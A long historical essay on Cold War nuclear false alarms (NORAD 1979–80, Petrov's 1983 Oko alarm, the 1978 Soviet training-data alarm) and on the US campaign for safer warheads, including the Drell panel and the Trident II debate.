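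- New software traced each message to make sure that what went out matched what NORAD had put in.
- NORAD's staff got a display of everything they were sending, and an alarm sounded if a real warning went out.
- SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the crews, under most conditions.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open so that they could quickly identify a false display.

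Some of the deeper problems predated the false alarms. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard type of military computer that was too weak, which delayed 49 requirements for missile warning. GAO complained about this in 1978. It later told Congress that the Air Force had accepted the system anyway in September 1979, two months before the first alarm. Hart and Goldwater also blamed slow government purchasing rules for leaving NORAD with obsolete equipment. GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the delays or the false alarms, and attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and weak software checks.

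Outside scrutiny clearly helped to expose these faults, but it is harder to show that it forced the repairs. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written days after the second June alarm, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an independent commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not "be left to review the problems alone". He also hoped that putting former Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger in charge would keep him from criticising Carter that summer. Brown promised to be "brutally honest internally" but wanted to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. By the time Hart and Goldwater reported in October, NORAD had already made most of the changes listed above.

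False warnings continued after the repairs. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the earlier alarms. According to the summary of its testimony, false events had not stopped and the command posts' computers still did not process data identically. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the failures had continued after 1980 but that none had led the military to raise its alert level.

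## The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from NORAD's computers, and officers dismissed them because satellites showed no launches. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the error came from a satellite. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a command centre south of Moscow received warnings that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false, and many people now credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

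### How Oko watched for missiles

Oko (an old Russian word for "eye") was the Soviet satellite system for detecting launches of American ICBMs. Its satellites circled the Earth twice a day in long, narrow orbits, ranging from about 600 km to 39,700 km in altitude (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Each could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, while it was near the top of its orbit.

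From there, high above northern Europe, the satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the visible edge of the Earth. A rising missile would soon appear against black space, where its hot exhaust stood out. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains a second advantage. Sunlight reflected from the ground or from low cloud had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb infrared light at certain wavelengths. Forden, Podvig and Postol believe that the designers tuned the sensors to those wavelengths. The air then dimmed the reflected sunlight, which reduced false alarms, but it also hid a missile for roughly the first minute of its flight, until it had climbed at least 10 km.

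(Forden and his co-authors put the top of the orbit at 32,000 km and the bottom at 1,200 km. A satellite in that orbit would circle the Earth in under ten hours, so Podvig's figures fit the twelve-hour orbit better.)

The grazing view also suited what Soviet industry could build. Early Soviet sensors probably could not pick out a missile against the Earth's bright surface. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, would have been out of sight of Soviet ground stations if placed to look down on the United States.

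At six hours each, four satellites could just cover a full day. The designers planned for nine, so that several would watch at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all. In September 1983 only seven were working, which gave an average of

7 × 6 ÷ 24 = 1.75

satellites on watch at any moment. For part of the day, one satellite watched alone.

The satellites were also unreliable. Of the first thirteen, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a self-destruct package that triggered if it lost contact with the ground, and these packages destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed them in 1983. The military formally accepted Oko for service in late 1982, though it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

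### Sunlight on high cloud

The best-known explanation of the alarm is a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, who call it a guess. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. By their account, a line drawn from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have hit the sun just as the alarm sounded.

One proposed explanation is that scattered clouds lay high above the base, over most of the air that normally absorbed reflected sunlight. Clouds usually weaken light by scattering it in every direction. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected a much brighter beam to the sensor. As one cloud after another caught the light, the computer would have counted more launches.

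The idea that the clouds acted as a mirror is hard to reconcile with the time of day. It was just after midnight in Moscow but early afternoon in Montana, where the late September sun stood about 40 degrees above the horizon. Level cloud would have reflected sunlight upward at the same angle. Oko's satellites watched from within about 12 degrees of the horizon, so the reflected light would have passed well above Cosmos 1382. Tilted ice crystals or less direct scattering could still have sent sunlight to the sensor.

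There is better evidence that sunlight of some kind caused the false alarm. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Podvig also attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight.

### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov was a software engineer and the deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time improving Oko's software but regularly worked twelve-hour shifts at its command centre, Serpukhov-15.

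*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the night from a book by David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Petrov. A siren went off, and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer rated the warning's reliability as high. It then reported more launches, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's staff began to panic, and he shouted at them over an intercom to sit down and get on with their work. He later said his own legs had felt like cotton, according to the Sun Journal.

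The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They also had a live picture from the satellite, and it did not confirm any launch. Petrov gave several reasons for deciding that the alarm was false:

- He expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five.
- He thought a sudden attack was unlikely even though relations were very bad, because an American leader would have to be "completely crazy" to order one.
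- Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing unusual. At first this was only weak evidence against an attack, because the radars would also have shown nothing in the early minutes of a real one. They could detect a missile only about fifteen minutes before it landed, roughly halfway through its flight.

Podvig thinks the first alarm went automatically through the whole chain of command, as far as the General Staff. Petrov's own account suggests that officers there were calling him to ask for more information. Popular versions of the story instead treat Petrov as the only link between the satellites and the Soviet leadership. For example, Sweeney (2022) writes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that it was Petrov's job to alert his superiors.

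The sources also differ on what he did next. Forden and his co-authors write that he "took no action", while Podvig and the Sun Journal both report that he told his superiors the alarm was false. These versions are compatible if "no action" means that he did not confirm the attack. Either way, he could not have kept the alarm secret, but he added his judgement as the officer closest to the data.

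Even the date is not quite certain. One semi-official Russian history puts the alarm in July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

### The inquiry and the repairs

The commission that investigated the alarm reported to the minister of defence, so the military clearly considered it unusually serious. The minister also had a "stern conversation" with Oko's chief designer, according to the history that Podvig cites on his Russian Nuclear Forces Project website (2022). Podvig takes the commission's finding about the software from Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces at the time.

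Petrov came to believe that the investigators had wanted a scapegoat and had tried to blame human error so that nobody would have to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely, then praised him and promised him a reward that never came. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. He said the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

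The evidence partly supports him. Oko had serious faults when it entered service, and Petrov, who had judged the alarm correctly, received the only known formal reprimand. But the commission reportedly blamed the software, and the minister took the matter up with the designer. The investigators may also have questioned Petrov closely simply because improving that software was his main job. His treatment resembles that of Jeff Kennedy, who received both a reprimand and a medal from the US Air Force after the Damascus explosion.

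Engineers later changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also placed a geostationary satellite over the Atlantic, where it could watch the American missile fields from a different direction, so sunlight that dazzled one satellite would be unlikely to dazzle the other. Forden and his co-authors treat this satellite as evidence for their explanation. But Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered that position in 1981, with operations due to start in 1982. The plan was therefore older than the alarm, although the alarm may have made it more urgent.

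### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Podvig doubts that Petrov saved the world, though he accepts Petrov's account of the night and thinks he deserves the praise he received. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have done so.

At least three command centres stood between Petrov and a decision: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. False alarms had reached the General Staff before, and officers knew that the warning system was unreliable. Podvig is certain that someone would have recognised this alarm as false. He thinks that if everyone had believed it, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command, which was not a launch order, and waited for explosions. When none came within about half an hour, the error would have been obvious.

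A CIA report published by the National Security Archive in November 2025 contradicts this account. Drawing on secret Warsaw Pact writings, the report concluded that the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launching on warning. It also described "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", meaning that Soviet forces would try to strike first if they expected NATO to use nuclear weapons.

Podvig's sources are better on how the General Staff would have handled a satellite alarm, because they include men who worked on the Soviet command system. The CIA's analysts were describing how a war between the alliances might unfold. Podvig says that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning, but that doing so would have been extremely risky because the leaders would have had so little time.

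The possibility of a pre-emptive strike is a more serious objection, since leaders who had decided to strike first would not have waited for explosions. A satellite warning of five missiles alone would probably not have persuaded Soviet leaders to strike. But if they already believed that autumn that NATO was preparing to attack, the warning might have looked like confirmation.

### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

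On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in western Europe, which Votintsev called a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

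From 2 to 11 November, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated increases in alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

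There is good evidence that some Soviet forces reacted. Leonard Perroots, then an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, wrote in 1989 that the Soviet 4th Air Army had issued an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Two senior CIA officials, replying to Perroots, agreed that Soviet air forces in central Europe had gone on abnormally high alert. A Soviet veteran recalled that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff constantly monitored the exercise (National Security Archive, 2018). However, the Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

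In 1990 a board of presidential advisers examined the American records and interviewed officials. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger".

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes the claim that Moscow nearly went to war. He argues that it rests mostly on Gordievsky's recollections, which Gordievsky published in several versions and other authors then repeated. He adds that RYaN, the intelligence project that supposedly raised the alarm in Moscow, was still in research and development in 1983, and that the memoirs of senior Soviet officials do not mention Able Archer, although many describe the loss of the Korean airliner as a dangerous moment. Miles also found an East German record from July 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader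 the next year, said that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

American officials were divided too. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote an intelligence estimate in May 1984, thought Soviet leaders were "just rattling their pots and pans". The estimate concluded that they did not see a real danger of imminent war.

Miles is convincing about the top leadership. American analysts' belief that Soviet leaders were afraid is not direct evidence that they were, and nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that the leaders considered a first strike in November. But he relies partly on the absence of such documents, and many Soviet records remain closed. The fear was also not just propaganda for foreign readers, since a complaint appeared in a confidential Soviet military journal in February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations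 for "large-scale aggression".

There is stronger evidence for the alert in central Europe than for fear of an attack in the Kremlin, and the alert was dangerous even if the leaders were calm. Perroots advised against putting American forces on a matching alert, which might have convinced Soviet commanders that an attack was coming. A satellite alarm during the Soviet alert would have been more dangerous than the one in September, when no comparable nuclear alert is known to have been under way.

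This does not mean that Petrov alone could have stopped a war. His report made a serious mistake by his superiors less likely, but it probably removed only a small risk. Podvig acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

### The Soviet training-data alarm of 1978

An earlier Soviet alarm had the same kind of cause as NORAD's alarm of November 1979. On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. The site was most likely Mishelevka, near Irkutsk, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. To show the visitor how the system worked, the commander ran the site's combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors.

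The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system made a similar error when it processed the path of an American missile, which operators used for calibration, as if it were real. According to Podvig, neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

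| | Soviet Union, January 1978 | United States, November 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training data on a live system | Test data on a live system |
| Reason | Demonstration for a Party official | Software testing |
| Military reaction | No launch procedure; other reactions unknown | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| Publicity | None known at the time | Newspaper reports soon afterwards |
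| Recurrence | March 1979 | March 1980 |
| Known remedy | None | Separate test centre |

American officers had an easier task because their satellites and radars showed no incoming missiles. Soviet officers could not use the Oko satellites to check whether China had attacked, because in 1978 the system was still experimental and probably monitored only test launches from California.

Both organisations repeated the mistake, the Soviet one after 14 months and the American one after four. The clearest difference between them was outside scrutiny. The American alarm leaked quickly to the press, and Congress's auditors and two senators later examined NORAD's failures. No Soviet newspaper or legislature could have forced a similar inquiry. The Soviet military may have made its own repairs, but there is no public evidence either way.

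### Checking one sensor against another

The Soviet Union, like the United States, paired its satellites with radars, but the American combination was much stronger in 1983:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the satellites watched | Almost the whole Earth | American ICBM fields |
| How they watched | Looking down on the surface | At a grazing angle, against space |
| Radars | Some far forward, as in Greenland | On or near Soviet territory |
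| Submarine-launched missiles | Satellites and radars | Radars only |
| Launch possible before any explosion | Yes | Technically, but not the normal procedure |

The 1972 Soviet plan had included a third kind of sensor, an over-the-horizon radar that bounced its signals off the upper atmosphere. It could have checked a satellite alarm within minutes, but it never worked well enough. Petrov's crew could look at the satellite's picture, but that came from the same spacecraft as the alarm. For an independent check, they had to wait for the ground radars.

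The extra satellite added in 1984 only partly solved this problem. It viewed the missile fields from another angle, which helped prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight, but it was the same type as the others. A fault in their shared design or software could still have made them all fail.

The Soviet Union made up for weaker sensors mainly by planning to wait, so its leaders could tolerate uncertainty for longer, provided they followed their own procedure.

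In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues think that this time the satellites reassured Russian leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields.

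## Engineers, Congress and the Drell panel: pressure for safer US weapons

NORAD corrected the worst faults in its warning messages within months of the June 1980 alarms, but unsafe warheads stayed in service far longer. At the start of 1990, almost 22 years after Carl Walske set limits on the risk of accidental detonation, 48 per cent of American nuclear weapons still lacked ENDS, the safety system that engineers had designed to meet those limits. An expert panel of the House Armed Services Committee, which published the figure, said these weapons did not meet the government's own criteria. Some had been on bombers waiting to take off at short notice. Engineers at Sandia had been asking the government to modify or retire such weapons since 1974.

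### The Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973. The job gave him access to accident reports that most designers never saw, and he later said reading them "scared the hell out of me". By the end of the year he had concluded that weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk because they were so exposed to crashes and fires. He wanted to add ENDS to four older types of bomb, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

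Much of what is known about the next sixteen years comes from Stevens, who took part in the campaign and is openly contemptuous of some of its opponents. His dates and documents are more reliable than his account of other people's motives.

When Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal in February 1974, two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed it. They argued that asking for the work would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. In April Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission, but he made no commitment.

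They then put their concerns on the record in a letter from Fowler to Graves, dated 15 November 1974. It proposed a ten-year programme to retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others. In the meantime, Fowler wanted officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk of keeping these weapons on alert, and to limit the alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Peurifoy thought the letter caused an uproar because officials could no longer claim that nobody had warned them.

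Sandia also invited officials to see its display of burned and crushed weapon parts. Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who now held Walske's old post, was among the first to come. According to Stevens, Cotter and Graves were furious. But Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon arranged for the one new bomb then under development to require insensitive high explosive. He later joined Sandia and its campaign. By mid-1985 Sandia had briefed about 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside the laboratory.

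### Why the retrofits stalled

The Defense Department responded mainly by ordering more studies. Joint teams examined the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976, and Stevens praises their technical work. In 1977 Brodie turned the results into a timetable that the weapons factories could meet. The department accepted his goal in principle in March 1979, but it preferred to replace old weapons and would allow retrofits only if they did not interfere with making new ones. It approved two retrofit programmes, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and excluded seventeen, and only three retrofits went ahead.

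Cost was a real objection, though not an overwhelming one. Schlosser puts a retrofit at about $100,000 per weapon and cites an estimate of $360 million for the two most widely used Air Force bombs. That was less than 4 per cent of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend equipping B-52s with cruise missiles.

The armed services also had reason to fear that safety devices would make weapons unreliable. In the 1960s Livermore added a mechanical safety device to the W47, a submarine missile warhead. The device worked so badly that the Navy lost confidence that the warheads would explode. Schlosser writes that Livermore spent four years trying to fix the device before the Navy had to replace every warhead.

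Some officials doubted that the old weapons were dangerous. No accident had scattered plutonium since SAC stopped flying armed bombers in 1968. Around 1981 Harold Smith, a consultant to the Air Force's inspector general, argued that a fire would short-circuit an old weapon and disable it. Sandia's fire tests had already undermined that argument. But the inspector general got SAC to improve its firefighting and change how crews started the engines of B-52s on alert.

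The objection that weapons would be replaced anyway turned out to be the weakest, at least for the SRAM-A, the weapon that came to worry Sandia most. Bombers carried this short-range missile to attack targets such as air defences. A timeline that Stevens reproduces shows planners starting and abandoning at least three projects to replace or refurbish it before settling on a new missile, the SRAM II. Each new plan made a retrofit look wasteful, but none produced a replacement, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled the SRAM II in September 1991.

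The division of responsibilities made all these objections harder to overcome. The armed services set the requirements for a warhead and kept it once it was finished, while the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors paid for it. Peurifoy called the military "a customer who had no budget responsibility". The military also controlled much of the information about accidents, and Schlosser reports that the services eventually stopped telling Peurifoy about them.

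The Air Force could also weaken a safety feature in a new bomb. In 1977 the B61-5 became the first weapon to enter the stockpile with ENDS. One of the aircraft meant to carry it, the F-4, was too old to send it the proper arming signals, so the Air Force required a switch on the casing that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety devices. Under the proposed rules, ground crews would turn on the bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it on throughout the alert.

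Sandia objected that F-4s had suffered at least five relevant electrical faults in four years, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. Reviewers at an air base in West Germany approved the rules anyway, although Leon Smith, a Sandia director, thought crews could wait until just before take-off to turn on the bypass. Stevens says the Energy Department ordered Sandia to stop sending such objections directly to the department's headquarters.

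### The Clark and Moe reviews

On 15 September 1980, three days before the accident at Damascus began, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. The comparison is hard to check. The House Armed Services Committee's panel estimated that if the high explosive in one typical warhead detonated, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, which would cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up.

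In 1985 President Reagan appointed a group under William Clark, his former national security adviser, to consider whether to move the weapons programme from the Energy Department to the Defense Department. The group advised against the move, partly so that each department could continue to check the other on safety. It was also the first high-level group to criticise the delay in making weapons safer, calling it "distressing" that engineers had identified the technical means in 1973 but the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

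Congress acted on the group's main recommendation and created the Nuclear Weapons Council, whose duties included safety. But the Defense Department held two of the three seats, and the Energy Department had only an acting official in the other for most of the council's first three and a half years.

In 1988 the Energy Department commissioned a review of how it managed weapons safety, led by Gordon Moe, a consultant who had worked at Sandia. Moe's group warned that attention to safety had "waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the known problems. It wanted the Energy Department to chair the council whenever safety was on the agenda, and it proposed a separate safety committee that could take disputes to the council.

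The two reviews were less independent of Sandia than they appeared. The Clark group drew on a case study by Brodie, and Peurifoy sat on its secretariat. Peurifoy was also technical adviser to the Moe group, Stevens was a consultant to it, and Brodie was its executive secretary. These ties help explain why both groups agreed with Sandia, but that does not mean they were wrong. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official whom Stevens accuses of evading the issue, later insisted, against the Energy Department's wishes, that a joint study of the SRAM-A estimate the probability of an accident numerically. That study also found the missile's safety inadequate.

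### How the SRAM-A came off alert

In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council to Sandia to hear about the older weapons, but got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the Energy Department's under secretary that March. A year later Welber signed another warning letter, but he softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had intended, and he got no answer either. By then Sandia had asked its lawyers to check whether it had adequately warned the government, and they concluded that it had.

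The breakthrough came partly by luck. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague in New Mexico. Peurifoy briefed him, and Glenn offered to raise the problem with the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, whom he was about to meet. Moe was then able to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

The Pentagon kept the missiles on alert for another year. In May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress that they were concerned about the SRAM-A. On 25 May The Washington Post reported their testimony and revealed that the Defense Department had decided to keep the missile on alert. Within about two weeks, Cheney had ordered it taken off alert temporarily, and the House committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, had appointed three physicists to examine the safety of the stockpile. Cheney made the order permanent in December.

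### What the Drell panel found

Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel. Its other members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley. All three had advised the government on weapons for years and assumed that the United States would keep a nuclear arsenal.

The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. Only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive. For about three years, new computers had also allowed physicists to simulate an accidental detonation in three dimensions instead of two, and the results showed that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed. The government had quickly modified nuclear artillery shells to remove one such danger, and the panel called this response exemplary.

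The Drell panel wanted the burden of proof reversed, so that officials would have to show that a weapon was safe instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It thought this would require people whose careers did not depend on the answer. In the existing review groups, the service that used a weapon always chaired the discussion and usually supplied most of the members. The Energy Department official who chaired the new safety committee was by law a serving officer, in this case a one-star admiral, and some of the committee's other members had two stars. The panel proposed several changes:

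- A "red team" for each weapon system, drawn from both departments, would search for dangers that the designers had overlooked. None of its members could belong to the design team, and they could take unresolved disputes to the two secretaries.
- A joint advisory committee of experienced civilians and retired officers would oversee these reviews and report directly to both secretaries. The panel compared it to a British committee that already existed.
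- The Energy Department would chair the Nuclear Weapons Council on safety questions, as Moe had suggested, and the post held by the one-star admiral would be open to civilians.

The panel's technical goals were to put ENDS in every weapon, and both insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every weapon carried by aircraft. It saw no technical reason to delay. It also warned that taking an unsafe missile off alert was not enough if the military kept it in reserve, because crews would load it onto bombers in a hurry during a crisis.

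### The Trident II warhead

The hardest case was the Navy's new Trident II missile, which could carry eight W88 warheads in a ring around its third-stage rocket motor. Both the motor's propellant and the conventional high explosive in the warheads could detonate. If a crew dropped the missile while loading it onto a submarine, the motor might explode and drive fragments into a warhead at several points at once. One-point safety does not cover such an accident. The panel thought it could scatter plutonium and possibly produce a nuclear yield.

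The Navy and its designers had chosen these materials in 1983 to get the greatest range with a full load. The panel described what each safer choice would cost:

| Change | Cost to the missile |
|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive, same range and eight warheads | Modestly lower yield per warhead |
| Insensitive explosive, same yield and eight warheads | Perhaps 10 per cent less range |
| Insensitive explosive, same yield and range | Seven warheads instead of eight |
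| Less dangerous propellant in the third stage | 100–150 nautical miles, under 4 per cent of range |

Range mattered because a longer-range missile gives a submarine more ocean to hide in while keeping its targets within reach. The Navy also argued that its missiles, at isolated bases or at sea, were kept away from the runway crashes and fuel fires that threatened bombs. For that reason, officials in 1983 had judged the benefit of insensitive explosive almost insignificant. Crews could remove the loading danger without any redesign by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube, but the Navy's standard practice was to attach them first.

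The panel asked for an urgent policy review but stopped short of recommending that the Navy rebuild the missile. It pointed out that a pause in the production of new pits offered a chance to change the design. It also noted that arms control might soon force the Navy to put fewer warheads on each missile. A safer missile with a lighter load could then fly farther than the existing one.

The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder had already given Congress a more relaxed view in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, his September 1990 reply to questions from Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kidder agreed that insensitive explosive would make the Trident II safer, but thought tests so far suggested the missile could meet current requirements without it. He knew of no accident in which a submarine missile had scattered plutonium. Still, he thought the exemption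 obliged the Navy to take stricter precautions when handling and loading its missiles. If the government did want a safer warhead, he wrote, it could adapt one already under development for the SRAM II.

For the rest of the stockpile, Kidder recommended retiring, replacing or retrofitting the older weapons. He wanted the military to stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and to keep armed bombers away from busy runways. These measures were cheap and did not require designing a better warhead.

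Fascell's committee had asked about safety because of a dispute over nuclear testing. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* that in 1990 safety became the weapons laboratories' leading argument against a comprehensive test ban, a treaty to end all nuclear test explosions. Electrical systems could be improved without nuclear tests, but the Drell panel also wanted research into radically safer designs. One of these would keep the plutonium in a hardened capsule away from the explosive until the weapon was armed, much like the separate cores of the 1950s. Kidder warned that developing such a weapon would take a very large number of tests.

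Von Hippel found little disagreement between the two reports about existing dangers or short-term repairs. He suggested they differed over new designs because Kidder considered a test ban important and the panel had not addressed the question. He also thought the panel feared a plutonium accident might turn the public against nuclear deterrence, as many people had turned against nuclear power.

Much of the disagreement over Trident II was about the burden of proof. Kidder relied on a clean record and on tests that had shown no problem. The panel replied, in effect, that there was too little evidence to say whether, or how well, the missile met modern standards. The panel's position was stronger, since a clean record is weak evidence about such small risks. But it made a clearer case for better analysis and safer loading than for an expensive redesign.

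### What changed after 1990

In 1991 Cheney and Watkins signed a joint policy giving safety, security, control and effectiveness "paramount importance". This was part of what the panel had asked for, but the policy did not say which should come first when they conflicted. The safety committee inspired by Moe's review did not last long. Stevens writes that the departments sent increasingly junior people to it, and in 1994 they merged it into another committee, although Richard Hahn of the Energy Department, an original member of the safety committee, objected in writing.

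The Navy kept the W88 and its conventional explosive. Kidder had predicted in 1990 that five types of missile warhead would still lack insensitive explosive after the planned retirements. Three of them, the W76, W78 and W88, were still in service at the start of 2026. When the Energy Department overhauled the W88 in the 2020s, it replaced the ageing conventional explosive with new explosive of the same kind. It plans to replace the W78 with a warhead that uses insensitive explosive, but not until the 2030s.

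The United States has come closer to meeting the panel's other goals. Every warhead in service now has ENDS, and every bomb and air-launched cruise missile has insensitive explosive, though not all of these bombs and missiles have fire-resistant pits.

### Congress or the end of the Cold War?

The timing suggests that Congress and the press forced the decision to take the SRAM-A off alert. The Berlin Wall had been open for six months when the Pentagon decided to keep the missile on alert, so better relations with the Soviet Union had not been enough to remove it. Cheney reversed that decision within about two weeks of the newspaper report. He could do this without ending the bomber alert because the bombers could carry other weapons.

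But Congress had known about the problem for years. The Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons in 1978. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House committee that the budget left out the money requested for safety improvements. Neither warning led to a quick repair. By 1990 the public knew about a specific danger, and the military could give up one missile much more easily than in 1980.

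President Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991 and withdrew the Army's nuclear artillery shells from service. This decision, made as the Soviet Union was collapsing, removed far more old weapons from danger than Sandia's retrofits had. The SRAM-A would probably have come off alert then even if Congress and the press had done nothing. On that assumption, their pressure added about fifteen months of safety, after a delay of nearly sixteen years.

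Neither pressure was enough to change the Trident II, because a safer design would have meant rebuilding a new missile and accepting less range or payload. Outside reviewers were most effective when the military could solve the problem by giving up something it no longer badly needed.

### Soviet oversight

In the Soviet Union, military representatives inspected warheads at the factories before accepting them. In principle, the designers at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 could have challenged the military as Sandia's did. The public record does not show whether any of them campaigned to withdraw an unsafe weapon, or what happened if they tried.

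The Soviet government set up commissions to investigate accidents such as the R-16 explosion and the 1983 false alarm. These commissions could be technically competent and criticise senior people, but they reported to the leaders and ministries responsible for the weapons. The Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, approved what the Communist Party leadership had decided. It held no hearing like the one at which the American laboratory directors publicly contradicted the Pentagon.

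The 12th GUMO's own methods were strict. Vladimir Verkhovtsev (2011), a former head of the directorate, describes them in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Safety of Nuclear Weapons"). At least three people work on a warhead together, following written steps in a fixed order, with one person responsible for each operation. Inspectors check the work, and the directorate regularly tests its staff. He says its scientists revised their methods for assessing radiation accidents after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

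These checks guard against careless handling, but they are less likely to expose a flaw in the warhead's design or in the rules. The directorate also combined several roles that American reviewers wanted to separate. Verkhovtsev says the reorganised Defence Ministry system brought together research, setting requirements for warheads, monitoring their development and accepting them into service. He also lists strict secrecy among the principles that prevent unauthorised use. Secrecy may help prevent it, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the rest of the system.

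Verkhovtsev claims that no Soviet or Russian nuclear warhead has ever been involved in an accident. That cannot be true in the ordinary sense of "accident", because submarines sank with nuclear weapons aboard and a warhead was blown into the bay at Vilyuchinsk. He may mean only warheads in his directorate's care, in which case the claim is plausible but impossible to check.

Russia received some outside help after the Soviet collapse. In late 1991 the US Congress began funding the programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which supplied Russia with safer rail cars for warheads, protective covers and emergency equipment. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. The United States also paid for equipment to screen the 12th GUMO's staff, and by 2011 the directorate was giving polygraph tests to everyone who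 handled warheads, according to Verkhovtsev.

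## What the American and Soviet records can show

Verkhovtsev's claim that no Soviet warhead was ever in an accident is hard to test because Russia has released almost no documents on the subject. The United States has released far more, yet researchers still disagree about whether it had 32 serious accidents or twice as many.

### Where the evidence comes from

The American military wrote the first public accounts. The Air Force released 26 accident summaries in 1977. After the Damascus explosion, researchers from the Defense and Energy Departments reviewed the files in December 1980 and January 1981 and produced a list of 32 accidents, which the Center for Defense Information reprinted with its own comments.

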